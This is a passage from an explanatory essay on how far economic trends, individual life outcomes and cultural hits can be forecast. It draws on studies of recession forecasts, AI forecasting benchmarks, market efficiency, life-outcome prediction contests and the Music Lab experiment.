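Economists rarely predict a recession a year ahead. Their equations are much less reliable than those of meteorologists, many of their data arrive only monthly or quarterly, and the people they study may react to a forecast.

### The record of recession forecasts

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, giving 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The table shows how the average forecast of private economists performed as each recession approached.

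| Forecast made in | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 percentage points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as well, foreseeing 6 recessions in April of the year before they happened and 113 by October of the year they happened. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a larger count, which included economies as small as Nauru's. In that count, the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they happened.

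These counts understate what economists knew, because an economist who thinks a recession has a 30% chance will usually still forecast growth. In April of the year before, the average forecast showed output falling in 13 cases, and it fell in 5 of them (38%). Recessions occurred in only 12% of years in the sample, so these warnings were informative but rare.

Economists also seem to have been slow to use the information they had. An and colleagues found that economists cut their forecasts in a series of small steps before a recession. If one cut reliably leads to another, a better forecaster could make both at once. Economists underestimated booms in a similar way, which suggests that fear of announcing bad news was not the main problem. A superintelligence could avoid these delays without new data. It might improve most on economists' forecasts in the year of the recession. In April of that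 year, economists still missed 69 of the 153 recessions, although some of the evidence must already have existed.

When a forecast is made a year ahead, the event that decides the outcome may not have happened yet. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*, the head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives the example of the Strait of Hormuz closing during the 2026 Iran war. Oil prices jumped, and the forecast chance of an American recession that year rose from about 25% to about 35%.

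### Testing AI models without leaked answers

Researchers cannot test an AI model's forecasting just by asking it to predict the 2008 recession, because its training data describe what happened. Some researchers tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models follow this instruction. In one prompt, they told the model that the date was May 2005 and asked it to forecast the American interest rate a year ahead, using no knowledge from after May 2002 except a few statistics in the prompt. One model answered 5%, which was exactly right.

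That answer could have come from good reasoning, so Eliseev and Seleznev also gave models the same statistics with a false date far in the future. A model that followed the instruction should make the same forecasts for both dates. None of the models did so consistently enough to pass. Good forecasts of past events are therefore weak evidence that these models can predict future ones.

One way to keep later knowledge from leaking into a forecast is to train models only on text from before the forecast date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and reports that leakage is a problem in financial forecasting. But leakage does not explain every success. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models trained this way could extract signals from news, and that these signals produced strong returns in simulated portfolios.

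Another solution is to ask about figures that nobody has published yet. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI models with web search estimate 16 American economic indicators for November 2025 to March 2026, updating each estimate every hour until the official release. The main score gave more weight to indicators that move share prices more. A score of 0 matches the median estimate of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg, and 1 is perfect. The best model, GPT-5, effectively tied with the economists at 0.004, and the other three scored between −0.028 and −0.122.

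All four models missed sharp reversals. Industrial production fell by 0.5% in March, but they all predicted a rise of between 0.15% and 0.3%. Retail sales rose by 1.7% that month, and none of the models predicted more than 0.6%. The economists did better on retail sales, predicting 1.4%, but they also expected industrial production to rise. Like the economists' forecasts before recessions, the models' forecasts stayed too close to the recent trend.

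These estimates were for months that had ended or nearly ended, so they were much easier to make than forecasts a year ahead. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In July and August 2026, a team of agents built on one of the same models did better than a single agent, scoring 0.020 against −0.080. For some indicators, though, there is almost no room for improvement. The economists' estimate of consumer price inflation was within 0.1 percentage points of the official figure in four of the five months.

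### Structural change

Economic forecasts fail partly because the relationships in past data can change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that many of these relationships depend on what people expect the government to do, so a change of policy can destroy them. This is known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose that unemployment is

5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

While people expect 2% inflation, unemployment falls to 4% whenever inflation reaches 4%. A government that sees this in the data might conclude that permanent 4% inflation would keep unemployment at 4%. But once people come to expect 4% inflation, the gap between actual and expected inflation is zero, and unemployment returns to 5%. The formula didn't change, but the forecast failed because it treated people's expectations as fixed.

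Economists responded with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are meant to derive an economy's behaviour from people's tastes, the available technology and random shocks. McDonald and Shalizi (2022) explain in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* that economists hoped tastes and technology would stay the same when policy changed. A superintelligence that understood how people form expectations might deal with the Lucas critique better than these models do, at least when a government announces its policy in advance.

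The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry emphasised a simpler kind of change, a shift in the average around which an economy fluctuates. Suppose growth has averaged 3% a year, and a forecaster expects half of any departure from this average to disappear by the next quarter:

forecast = 3 + 0.5 × (latest growth − 3).

If average growth then falls to 1%, the forecaster will still predict 2% when growth is 1%. Growth in the next quarter will on average be 1%, so the forecaster will keep overestimating it by a percentage point. Someone who assumed that growth would stay at its latest rate would not have this bias.

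A more intelligent forecaster would notice the shift sooner, but random shocks would hide it at first. If these shocks typically move growth by 2 points a quarter, the average of 16 quarterly forecast errors is uncertain by about half a point (2/√16), so it would take four years of data for the one-point bias to be twice as large as the uncertainty. Information about the cause, such as a war or a banking crisis, could reveal the shift much earlier, but no amount of analysis of the growth figures alone could reveal it before it happened.

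### How much data a model needs

The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since 1945, so economists have few examples to learn from. McDonald and Shalizi tested how much data a standard DSGE model needs, under very favourable conditions. They used a well-known model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters with seven data series, including inflation, wages and investment. They simulated an economy that followed the model exactly, fitted the same model to 25 years of the simulated data, and used it to predict the next 1,000 quarters. They then increased the amount of data used for fitting, up to 275 years, and repeated the whole exercise 100 times.

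The forecasts stopped improving once the model had about 100 years of data. Their average error stayed slightly above that of a forecaster who knew all the model's true parameters. Many parameter estimates were still wrong after 275 years of data. In a much longer simulation, a badly estimated model fitted the data at least as well as the true model should for about the first 12,000 years. McDonald and Shalizi conclude that reliable estimates would require at least thousands of years of data from an economy that never changed.

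A superintelligence that knew the laws of this simulated economy perfectly would forecast it only slightly better than someone with a century of data, because most of the remaining error came from random shocks. In a real economy, some of these "shocks" are decisions and events that a forecaster with better information might see coming. Perfect knowledge of the laws would be more useful for predicting the effects of a new policy, since a model with wrong parameters can give good forecasts as long as nothing changes.

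Real economies also do not follow the model. McDonald and Shalizi tried all 5,039 possible ways of swapping the seven real data series, for example by giving the model hours worked in place of investment. The model predicted later data better with 38% of these rearrangements than with the correct arrangement by one measure, and with 51% by another. This is strong evidence that the model had not captured how the economy works, and a superintelligence might well find a better one.

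A superintelligence could also use millions of company accounts and payment records instead of seven quarterly series. Simulated data are less certain to help. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes training an AI model on artificial histories generated by a DSGE model. This gives the AI far more examples, but their only information comes from the real data used to set up the simulations and the assumptions of the economists who designed the DSGE model.

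### Why known patterns disappear from prices

Share prices, by contrast, are hard to predict because they already reflect other people's predictions. Suppose a share reliably rises from $100 on Thursday to $102 on Friday. Traders who notice will buy on Thursday, pushing that day's price towards $102 until no profit is left. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, this competition makes prices reflect the available information, so only unexpected news will move them much.

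Share prices tend to reflect what investors already expect. This limits how much a forecaster can profit, but not how much anyone can know about the economy. If every investor correctly expects a company's sales to double, its share price will already be high, so a trader can't profit from the forecast even though it is correct.

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop reflecting the information it provides. Suppose research costs each fund $1 million a year, and the funds that do it share $20 million of trading profits equally. More funds will join until there are 20, when each just covers its costs. If AI cuts the cost to $100,000, the same profits could support up to 200 funds, though in practice the profits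 would shrink because more research would leave fewer mistakes in prices.

Some profit must therefore remain for people who gather information. A superintelligence could earn more than its rivals if it did the same research more cheaply or did research that they could not.

### Claims that AI forecasters beat the market

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats two startup founders' claims that their AI systems were already doing this. One said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The other claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but both founders have products to promote, and FutureSearch gave him access to its forecaster for the article.

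Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the Kalshi result. If prices are fair and a trader adds no more money, no strategy has a better than 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. But someone might succeed if enough people tried, and only the winner's result would be worth reporting. The profits may also have come from something other than foresight. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that traders took about $40 million from Polymarket, another prediction market, in a year by exploiting inconsistent prices.

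FutureSearch reports in *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* that in August 2025 its AI agents forecast the long-term revenues, profit margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. It then built a portfolio that bet on the shares it judged most undervalued and against those it judged most overvalued. By May 2026 the portfolio had earned 21% a year more than its exposure to the market would explain. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average extra return by how much returns vary, was 3.1. If that is an annual figure, a portfolio picked without skill would do this well over nine months less than 1% of the time.

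This is interesting evidence because FutureSearch made the forecasts before the outcomes were known. But nobody invested real money in the portfolio, and FutureSearch cites it when selling forecasts. A company has little reason to advertise a portfolio that failed. Stock-pickers were also doing unusually well during this period, and in February 2026 they were beating their benchmarks at rates not seen since 2007, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Smart Money Wins as Tariff Whiplash Grips Markets* (2026).

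Tests with real money have been less encouraging. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, the same models lost only 1.1% on average, over a shorter period. The models had only basic tools, whereas FutureSearch builds elaborate research procedures around its models.

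The models could forecast well and still lose money trading. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that the classical link between accuracy and profit holds for only one market design. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the event has a 60% chance. A trader who knows the exact probability but pays 62 cents will lose 2 cents on average.

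In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed the public evidence up to August 2026. They found real progress in prediction, but no general AI method with a public record of lasting profits after costs and adjustment for risk. In one case they reviewed, a celebrated result disappeared when other researchers corrected an error that had let the model use future data. In another study, researchers recorded AI models' share recommendations every day before the outcomes were known, and found no statistically significant abnormal returns. Zhu and Cai note that successful firms may keep their methods secret, so the lack of a public record does not rule out that some have an edge.

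### Whether an edge would survive being shared

Hedge funds provide some of the best evidence on what happens as a forecasting method spreads. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) found that funds using AI outperformed others in the early years, but their advantage later declined, even among the first to adopt it. The newest tools may have renewed the advantage for a time. *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates that hedge funds adopting generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that did not, and that their trading made prices more efficient.

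Other evidence also suggests that competition makes market forecasts less profitable. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports that the returns from one group of AI forecasting strategies declined steadily between early 2023 and early 2025. Zhu and Cai describe a news-based trading signal that weakened as more people used ChatGPT. Competition may not have caused either decline, since market conditions also changed.

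Simulations show how competition could have this effect. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to a share's underlying value as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which investors who all rely on the same AI earn no excess profit, however much they spend on it. Real funds are not yet that similar. Chen and colleagues found that the returns of AI hedge funds moved together less than those of other funds.

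A single investor with a superintelligence could keep an advantage for longer. Stanford GSB describes a simulation in which an AI analyst increased returns sixfold over 30 years, largely because only one team had it. But even a sole owner's trades would move prices. Suppose a superintelligence correctly predicts that a share will rise from $100 to $110, and every $10 million it spends pushes the price up by $1. After it spends $100 million, the price is $110 and buying more would earn nothing. It earns about $5 million, or 5%, although it foresaw a 10% rise. To keep making money, it would have to find new mistakes in prices, and the total value of those mistakes would limit its profits.

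### What unlimited computation would add

Many economic models assume an equilibrium, such as a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly as much of each good as others want to sell. Equilibria can be extremely hard to compute. With 100 goods and ten possible prices for each, there are 10<sup>100</sup> combinations. Good methods avoid checking most of them, but computer scientists have proved that finding equilibria in some model markets is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. A machine with unlimited computing power could check every combination.

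A superintelligence modeling an economy might find more than one equilibrium. Suppose a bank will survive unless half its depositors withdraw their money. If everyone expects it to survive, nobody has a reason to withdraw, and it survives. If everyone expects it to fail, they all withdraw and it fails. The superintelligence can find both equilibria but cannot tell which will occur without information about what depositors believe.

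Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main problem for an economy is that the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about local conditions that nobody else does. Prices let people act on these facts without collecting them in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they never learn whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for the metal.

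The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in short supply and cutting them for goods in surplus. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he replied to Hayek and other critics that a computer could now solve the necessary equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old-fashioned computing device, but accepted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer and that markets would still be useful for those.

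Unlimited computation would remove Lange's reservation but not Hayek's objection, because solving the equations requires data as well as computation. A factory manager may know that a machine is about to break down and never record it. A company may hide its costs from a planner or a competitor. People may not know how much they would pay for a new product until they see it in a shop.

Hayek's argument is weaker now than in 1945, because companies and governments record many purchases, deliveries and payments as they happen. A superintelligence with access to these records could know much more about an economy than any planner Hayek had in mind, and it could learn still more from market prices. This advantage would come mainly from access to data, and people could limit it by keeping their records private.

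Unlimited computation would help even with only the data economists have today. As with the weather, a forecaster could work out the best probabilities the existing records allow, and it would probably recognise many recessions months earlier than economists do. A year ahead, it could warn that an economy was vulnerable to a rise in oil prices, but it might not be able to tell from economic records alone that a war was about to close the Strait of Hormuz.

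## How well individual lives and choices can be predicted

One person's behaviour is in one respect harder to forecast than a whole economy, where many individual differences cancel out across millions of people. But governments and researchers hold detailed records on individuals, and a forecaster can ask people what they plan to do. Accuracy depends heavily on the question. It is fairly easy to predict where someone will be in an hour, but very hard to predict a child's school grades six years ahead.

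### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, hundreds of researchers competed in the Fragile Families Challenge to predict how American families were doing when their children were 15 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The contest used data from a study that had followed families in large cities since the birth of a child around 2000. The study's staff had interviewed parents, children and teachers, tested the children and visited their homes.

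Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. This was easier than a true forecast because their models could learn from what had already happened to similar families. Even so, none of the 160 teams predicted any of the outcomes accurately.

| Outcome when the child was 15 | Best R-squared |
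|---|---|
| Child's average school grade | About 0.2 |
| Household's material hardship | About 0.2 |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | About 0.05 |
| Household's eviction | About 0.05 |
| Main carer's loss of a job | About 0.05 |
| Main carer's participation in job training | About 0.05 |

An R-squared of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had guessed the average for everyone. With an R-squared of 0.05, it was 2.5% smaller.

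The organisers also built a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

A model can have a low R-squared and still separate people at higher risk from those at lower risk, especially when the event is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, notes that only about 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model correctly divided families into two equal groups, one with a 2% chance of eviction and the other with a 10% chance. The second group's risk would be five times as high, but the R-squared would be only about 0.03, because most families in both groups would keep their homes.

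The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They also failed on the same children, mainly those with unusually high or low grades, and combining their predictions barely improved accuracy. This suggests they had found most of the patterns their methods could find in a few thousand cases. They would all have missed a pattern that only shows up in millions of cases.

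The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03. For the typical outcome, the chosen model's R-squared was only 0.01 higher than a single-variable model's.

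The most predictable outcomes were those that change slowly or follow a regular course, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height at age 9 did about as well as the best complex model. Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods and leave open whether newer ones would do better.

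### Where the errors come from

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. They divide the model's error into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

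In symbols, if *X* is everything on record about a child, *Y* is the child's grade and *f*(*X*) is the prediction, this is

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y* | *X*))²].

Irreducible error is the variation among children whose records are identical. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average for those children. Suppose two children have identical records, but one has a grade average of 2 and the other has a grade average of 4. The best possible prediction for both is 3, which gives an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 2.5 has squared errors of 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The irreducible error is 1, and the remaining 0.25 is learning error.

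The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error, one of which was important events after age 9. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because that term he was studying in the basement and playing video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

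Other facts were missing from the survey. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents helped her attend a better school. The survey also recorded some facts too crudely. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but their relationship was violent and frightening. Her grade average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

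These stories are plausible explanations, but the families already knew the outcomes when they told them. Many children lose a parent and still do well at school, so a forecaster who had known about the death of Bella's father might still have predicted her grades badly. The researchers had hoped to find a few missing variables that would greatly improve the predictions, but found none.

Learning error arises because there are too few children to learn from. A model that includes 1,000 variables and every pair of them has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the contestants had only 2,121 training cases. Data on more children would reduce only the learning error. Measuring more variables would reduce irreducible error but could make learning harder. Salganik told Ananthaswamy, in *The Book of Life*, that nobody can yet measure which error is larger.

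"Irreducible" here means irreducible with these records. A superintelligence with access to Charles's computer would have known about the video games, but only once he started playing them.

### Records of whole populations

National registers offer far more cases. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish records of jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital visits. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. From records for 2008 to 2015, it predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years. It did 11% better than the best alternative on the main measure of accuracy, and the researchers concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible.

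News reports said that life2vec was 78.8% accurate. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), which built the model, explained that this figure applies to a sample with equal numbers of people who died and people who survived. In the real population, more than 95% of the age group studied survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been more than 95% accurate.

If 300 out of 10,000 people died and life2vec correctly predicted 78.8% of both deaths and survivals, it would identify 236 of the people who died but also predict the deaths of about 2,056 who survived. Only about one in ten of those predicted to die would die. Their risk would still be about 12 times that of everyone else, which could be very useful to a doctor deciding whom to examine. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher, said she would not quit her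 job and "go to the Bahamas" because of such a prediction.

In a 2023 preprint of the study, Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died even though the model had put them at or near the lowest risk. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Better medical data might have revealed the cancers and the heart disease, but it probably wouldn't have helped predict the accidents.

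Language models can work with smaller datasets because they have already learned a good deal about how lives usually go. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained one on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given part of a life, it named the next recorded event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best standard method. It was much better at timing, and got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. Some of these events are easy to predict. The start of military service, for example, is almost always followed by its end. When asked to date a particular event further ahead, the model was off by 4.2 years on average.

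### Predicting who will have a child

A Dutch contest gives the best estimate of how much predictions of individual lives could still improve. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). Some teams used national registers covering about 6 million people, and others used a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

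The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) and recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. The best register model scored 0.59. The two samples had different birth rates, which affects the score, but the survey model still made smaller errors when the researchers tested both models on the same people.

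The survey had an advantage mainly because it included a question about whether people intended to have a child. A simple model that used only the answer to this question scored 0.64. More register data would probably not have closed the gap, because the best register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below a standard method. The language model had only 8 billion parameters, though, and Salganik expects larger ones to do better.

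Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a forecaster could do if they knew everyone's age, partnership status and true intentions. They simulated chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. Suppose a couple has a 5% chance of conceiving each month. To have a baby within three years, they must conceive in roughly the first 27 months, and there is a 25% chance (0.95<sup>27</sup>) that they will not. Because of this kind of randomness, the highest achievable score on the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure.

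If the simulation is right, better data and reasoning could improve on 0.76 only up to this ceiling. Medical tests might raise the ceiling by showing which couples are less fertile. But the simulation assumes that nobody changes their mind or separates from their partner, so the real ceiling could be lower.

### Everyday movements

People's daily routines are much more predictable. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of mobile-phone records from about 50,000 people. They estimated that someone who knew all of a person's earlier movements would still have about 0.8 bits of uncertainty about where that person would be in the next hour. That is less uncertainty than there is between two equally likely places. They calculated that an ideal algorithm could predict the location correctly up to about 93% of the time.

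This is a theoretical maximum, and it is high partly because people usually stay where they are. In 2017 Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard examined how well one could predict where people would go next when they left a place, and found a maximum of about 71%. A forecaster can learn from location records that someone is at work on most Tuesday afternoons, but may not be able to learn from them when that person will change jobs.

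### Simulated people

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to simulate 1,052 Americans. They interviewed each person for two hours and gave the model the transcripts, and it then answered survey questions as each person. Its answers matched the real ones about 69% of the time. People repeated their own answers only about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations based only on facts such as age, sex and race reached about 71% on the same scale.

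How consistently people repeat their own answers is a useful comparison for a forecaster's accuracy, but a forecaster can exceed it. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, at random. Their answers on two occasions will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

Later tests on new questions were less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins", language models supplied with extensive data about each person, across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The personal data helped the twins predict how people differed from one another, but barely improved predictions of exact answers or group averages.

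Group averages are easier to predict than individual choices because individual errors can cancel out. If 60% of voters support a policy, a forecaster who knows only this figure can predict the total in a large sample almost exactly. But their best guess is that each individual voter supports it, which is wrong 40% of the time. Park and colleagues' simulations reproduced the average results of several experiments very well, even though they often gave the wrong answer for a particular person.

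Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For people outside its training data, it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice they made, compared with about 57% for existing psychological models. Centaur's input includes the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, so it has very recent and relevant data. Newer models may do better still, but these are simple choices that people make minutes apart in a laboratory.

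### Noise in the brain

Some of this inconsistency may come from the brain itself. Nerve cells communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues added single spikes to nerve cells in the part of the rat brain that processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike caused about 28 more in the cells connected to it. If every extra spike had the same effect and nothing damped the growth, there would be about 22,000 extra spikes two steps later.

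A forecaster would therefore soon lose track of the exact pattern of spikes, even after a nearly perfect scan. If Albrecht and Phillips are right that the noise in nerve signals is ultimately quantum, no scan could remove the uncertainty.

But behaviour may not depend on the exact pattern of spikes. London and colleagues concluded that a brain this noisy probably carries most of its information in how often neurons fire, rather than in the precise timing of each spike. If 1,000 neurons have independent noise, the noise in their average activity is about 32 times smaller than in a single neuron. This helps explain why people can reliably say their own name or drive home.

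Noise should matter most when a choice is close. In a simple model, a person chooses A over B if A's appeal minus B's, plus random noise, is above zero. If the difference in appeal is three times the typical size of the noise, the person chooses A 99.9% of the time. This falls to 69% if the difference is half the typical size of the noise, and to 50% if there is no difference. A forecaster who knew everything about the person except the noise could not predict the choice more accurately than this. Most close choices have little effect, but a few, such as whether to go to the party where someone meets their future spouse, can change the rest of a person's life.

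There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht showed in 2008 that rats could learn to respond when an experimenter stimulated a single neuron, but the rats detected the stimulation only slightly more often than chance. A few spikes can therefore affect behaviour, although they usually do not.

### What unlimited computation would add

A forecaster with unlimited computing power but only the records that exist today could reduce learning error by testing every possible model of how lives develop. Some of that error would remain, because chance differences among a few thousand children can hide a weak pattern from any method. The forecaster could partly make up for this with evidence from elsewhere, including every published study of child development.

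A superintelligence could also extract more from records that people have barely used. *Large language models predict cognition and education* describes predictions from essays by British people born in 1958. These predictions were clearly better than ones based on genetic data and nearly as good as ones based on teachers' assessments. Messages, recordings and medical scans may contain much more, and if a superintelligence could read them, it would probably know many people better than their friends do.

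Simulating a person's brain would require measuring its roughly 86 billion neurons, most of which have thousands of connections, and nobody can do that in a living person. Without those measurements, a forecaster with unlimited computing power could still simulate every brain that fits what it knows about the person and count how many make each choice. If 97% of the simulated brains accept a job offer, the forecast is nearly certain, but if 55% do, the forecaster can say only that the choice is close. More computing power would not improve that forecast.

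Over several years, a forecast also depends on the person's surroundings. A perfect simulation of Bella's brain at age 9 would not have included her father's death, so the forecaster would have had to predict his life too. If it had kept watching the family, it could have revised its forecast of her grades as soon as he died.

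## Why hits, fads and uprisings are hard to foresee

Errors in predicting individuals cancel out across a large group only if people choose more or less independently. If they copy one another, a few early choices can spread through the whole group, so even a forecaster who knew everyone's tastes might not know which song would top the charts.

Once a song is a hit, people tend to explain its success by its quality. They cannot check this explanation because they never see what would have happened if the first listeners had been different people. In an experiment called Music Lab, sociologists addressed this problem by letting the same market develop eight times.

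### The Music Lab experiment

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. About a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers measured each song's appeal by its share of this group's downloads. They randomly divided the other participants among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, each with its own download counts starting at zero. These participants also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

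In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) describe two versions of an experiment in which some participants could see how many times each song had been downloaded. The first version showed the songs in random order, and the second ranked them by downloads. Participants who saw the download counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first version and almost a 50% chance in the second.

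The table shows the effect on inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all.

| Version | Gini without download counts | Gini in the eight worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Ranked by downloads | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The most popular songs also differed from world to world. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. In both versions, this was clearly greater than the difference between random halves of the group that saw no counts. It was about 50% greater in the ranked version than in the unranked one, although that increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

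The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Lockdown*, by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in appeal, and Duncan Watts later said that it came first in one world and 40th in another.

### How early luck becomes lasting success

A model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how this can happen even when two songs are equally good. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If each colour is a song and each draw is a download, every download makes the next one more likely to be of the same song.

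The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has a probability of

*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!,

where *k*! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. There are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the total chance of *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. As the draws continue, the red share settles down, and the value it settles at is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

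At the start, someone who can't predict the individual draws can't forecast the final share of red balls. Their best guess is 50%, which has an R-squared of 0. But the final share soon becomes predictable. After *n* draws, the best forecast is the current share, which has an R-squared of *n*/(*n* + 2), or 0.33 after one draw, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after 100.

The urn also shows why hits seem inevitable in hindsight. Any series of draws from it is exactly as likely as it would be from an urn whose share of red balls someone picked at random beforehand and never changed. Someone who saw only one series could not tell whether red had an advantage from the start or was lucky early on.

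### When good songs recover

In the urn, an early lead never fades. In a follow-up to Music Lab published in 2008, Salganik and Watts tested whether the same was true of people. They let a ranking of songs form and then inverted it, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded. Among the 12,207 participants, the false ranking became partly true, because most songs that gained from the swap went on to attract more downloads. But the best songs eventually regained their popularity.

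Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the download counts influenced which songs people sampled but not which of those they downloaded. People may have ignored the rankings once they had heard a song. If so, a good song can recover from a low ranking once enough people try it.

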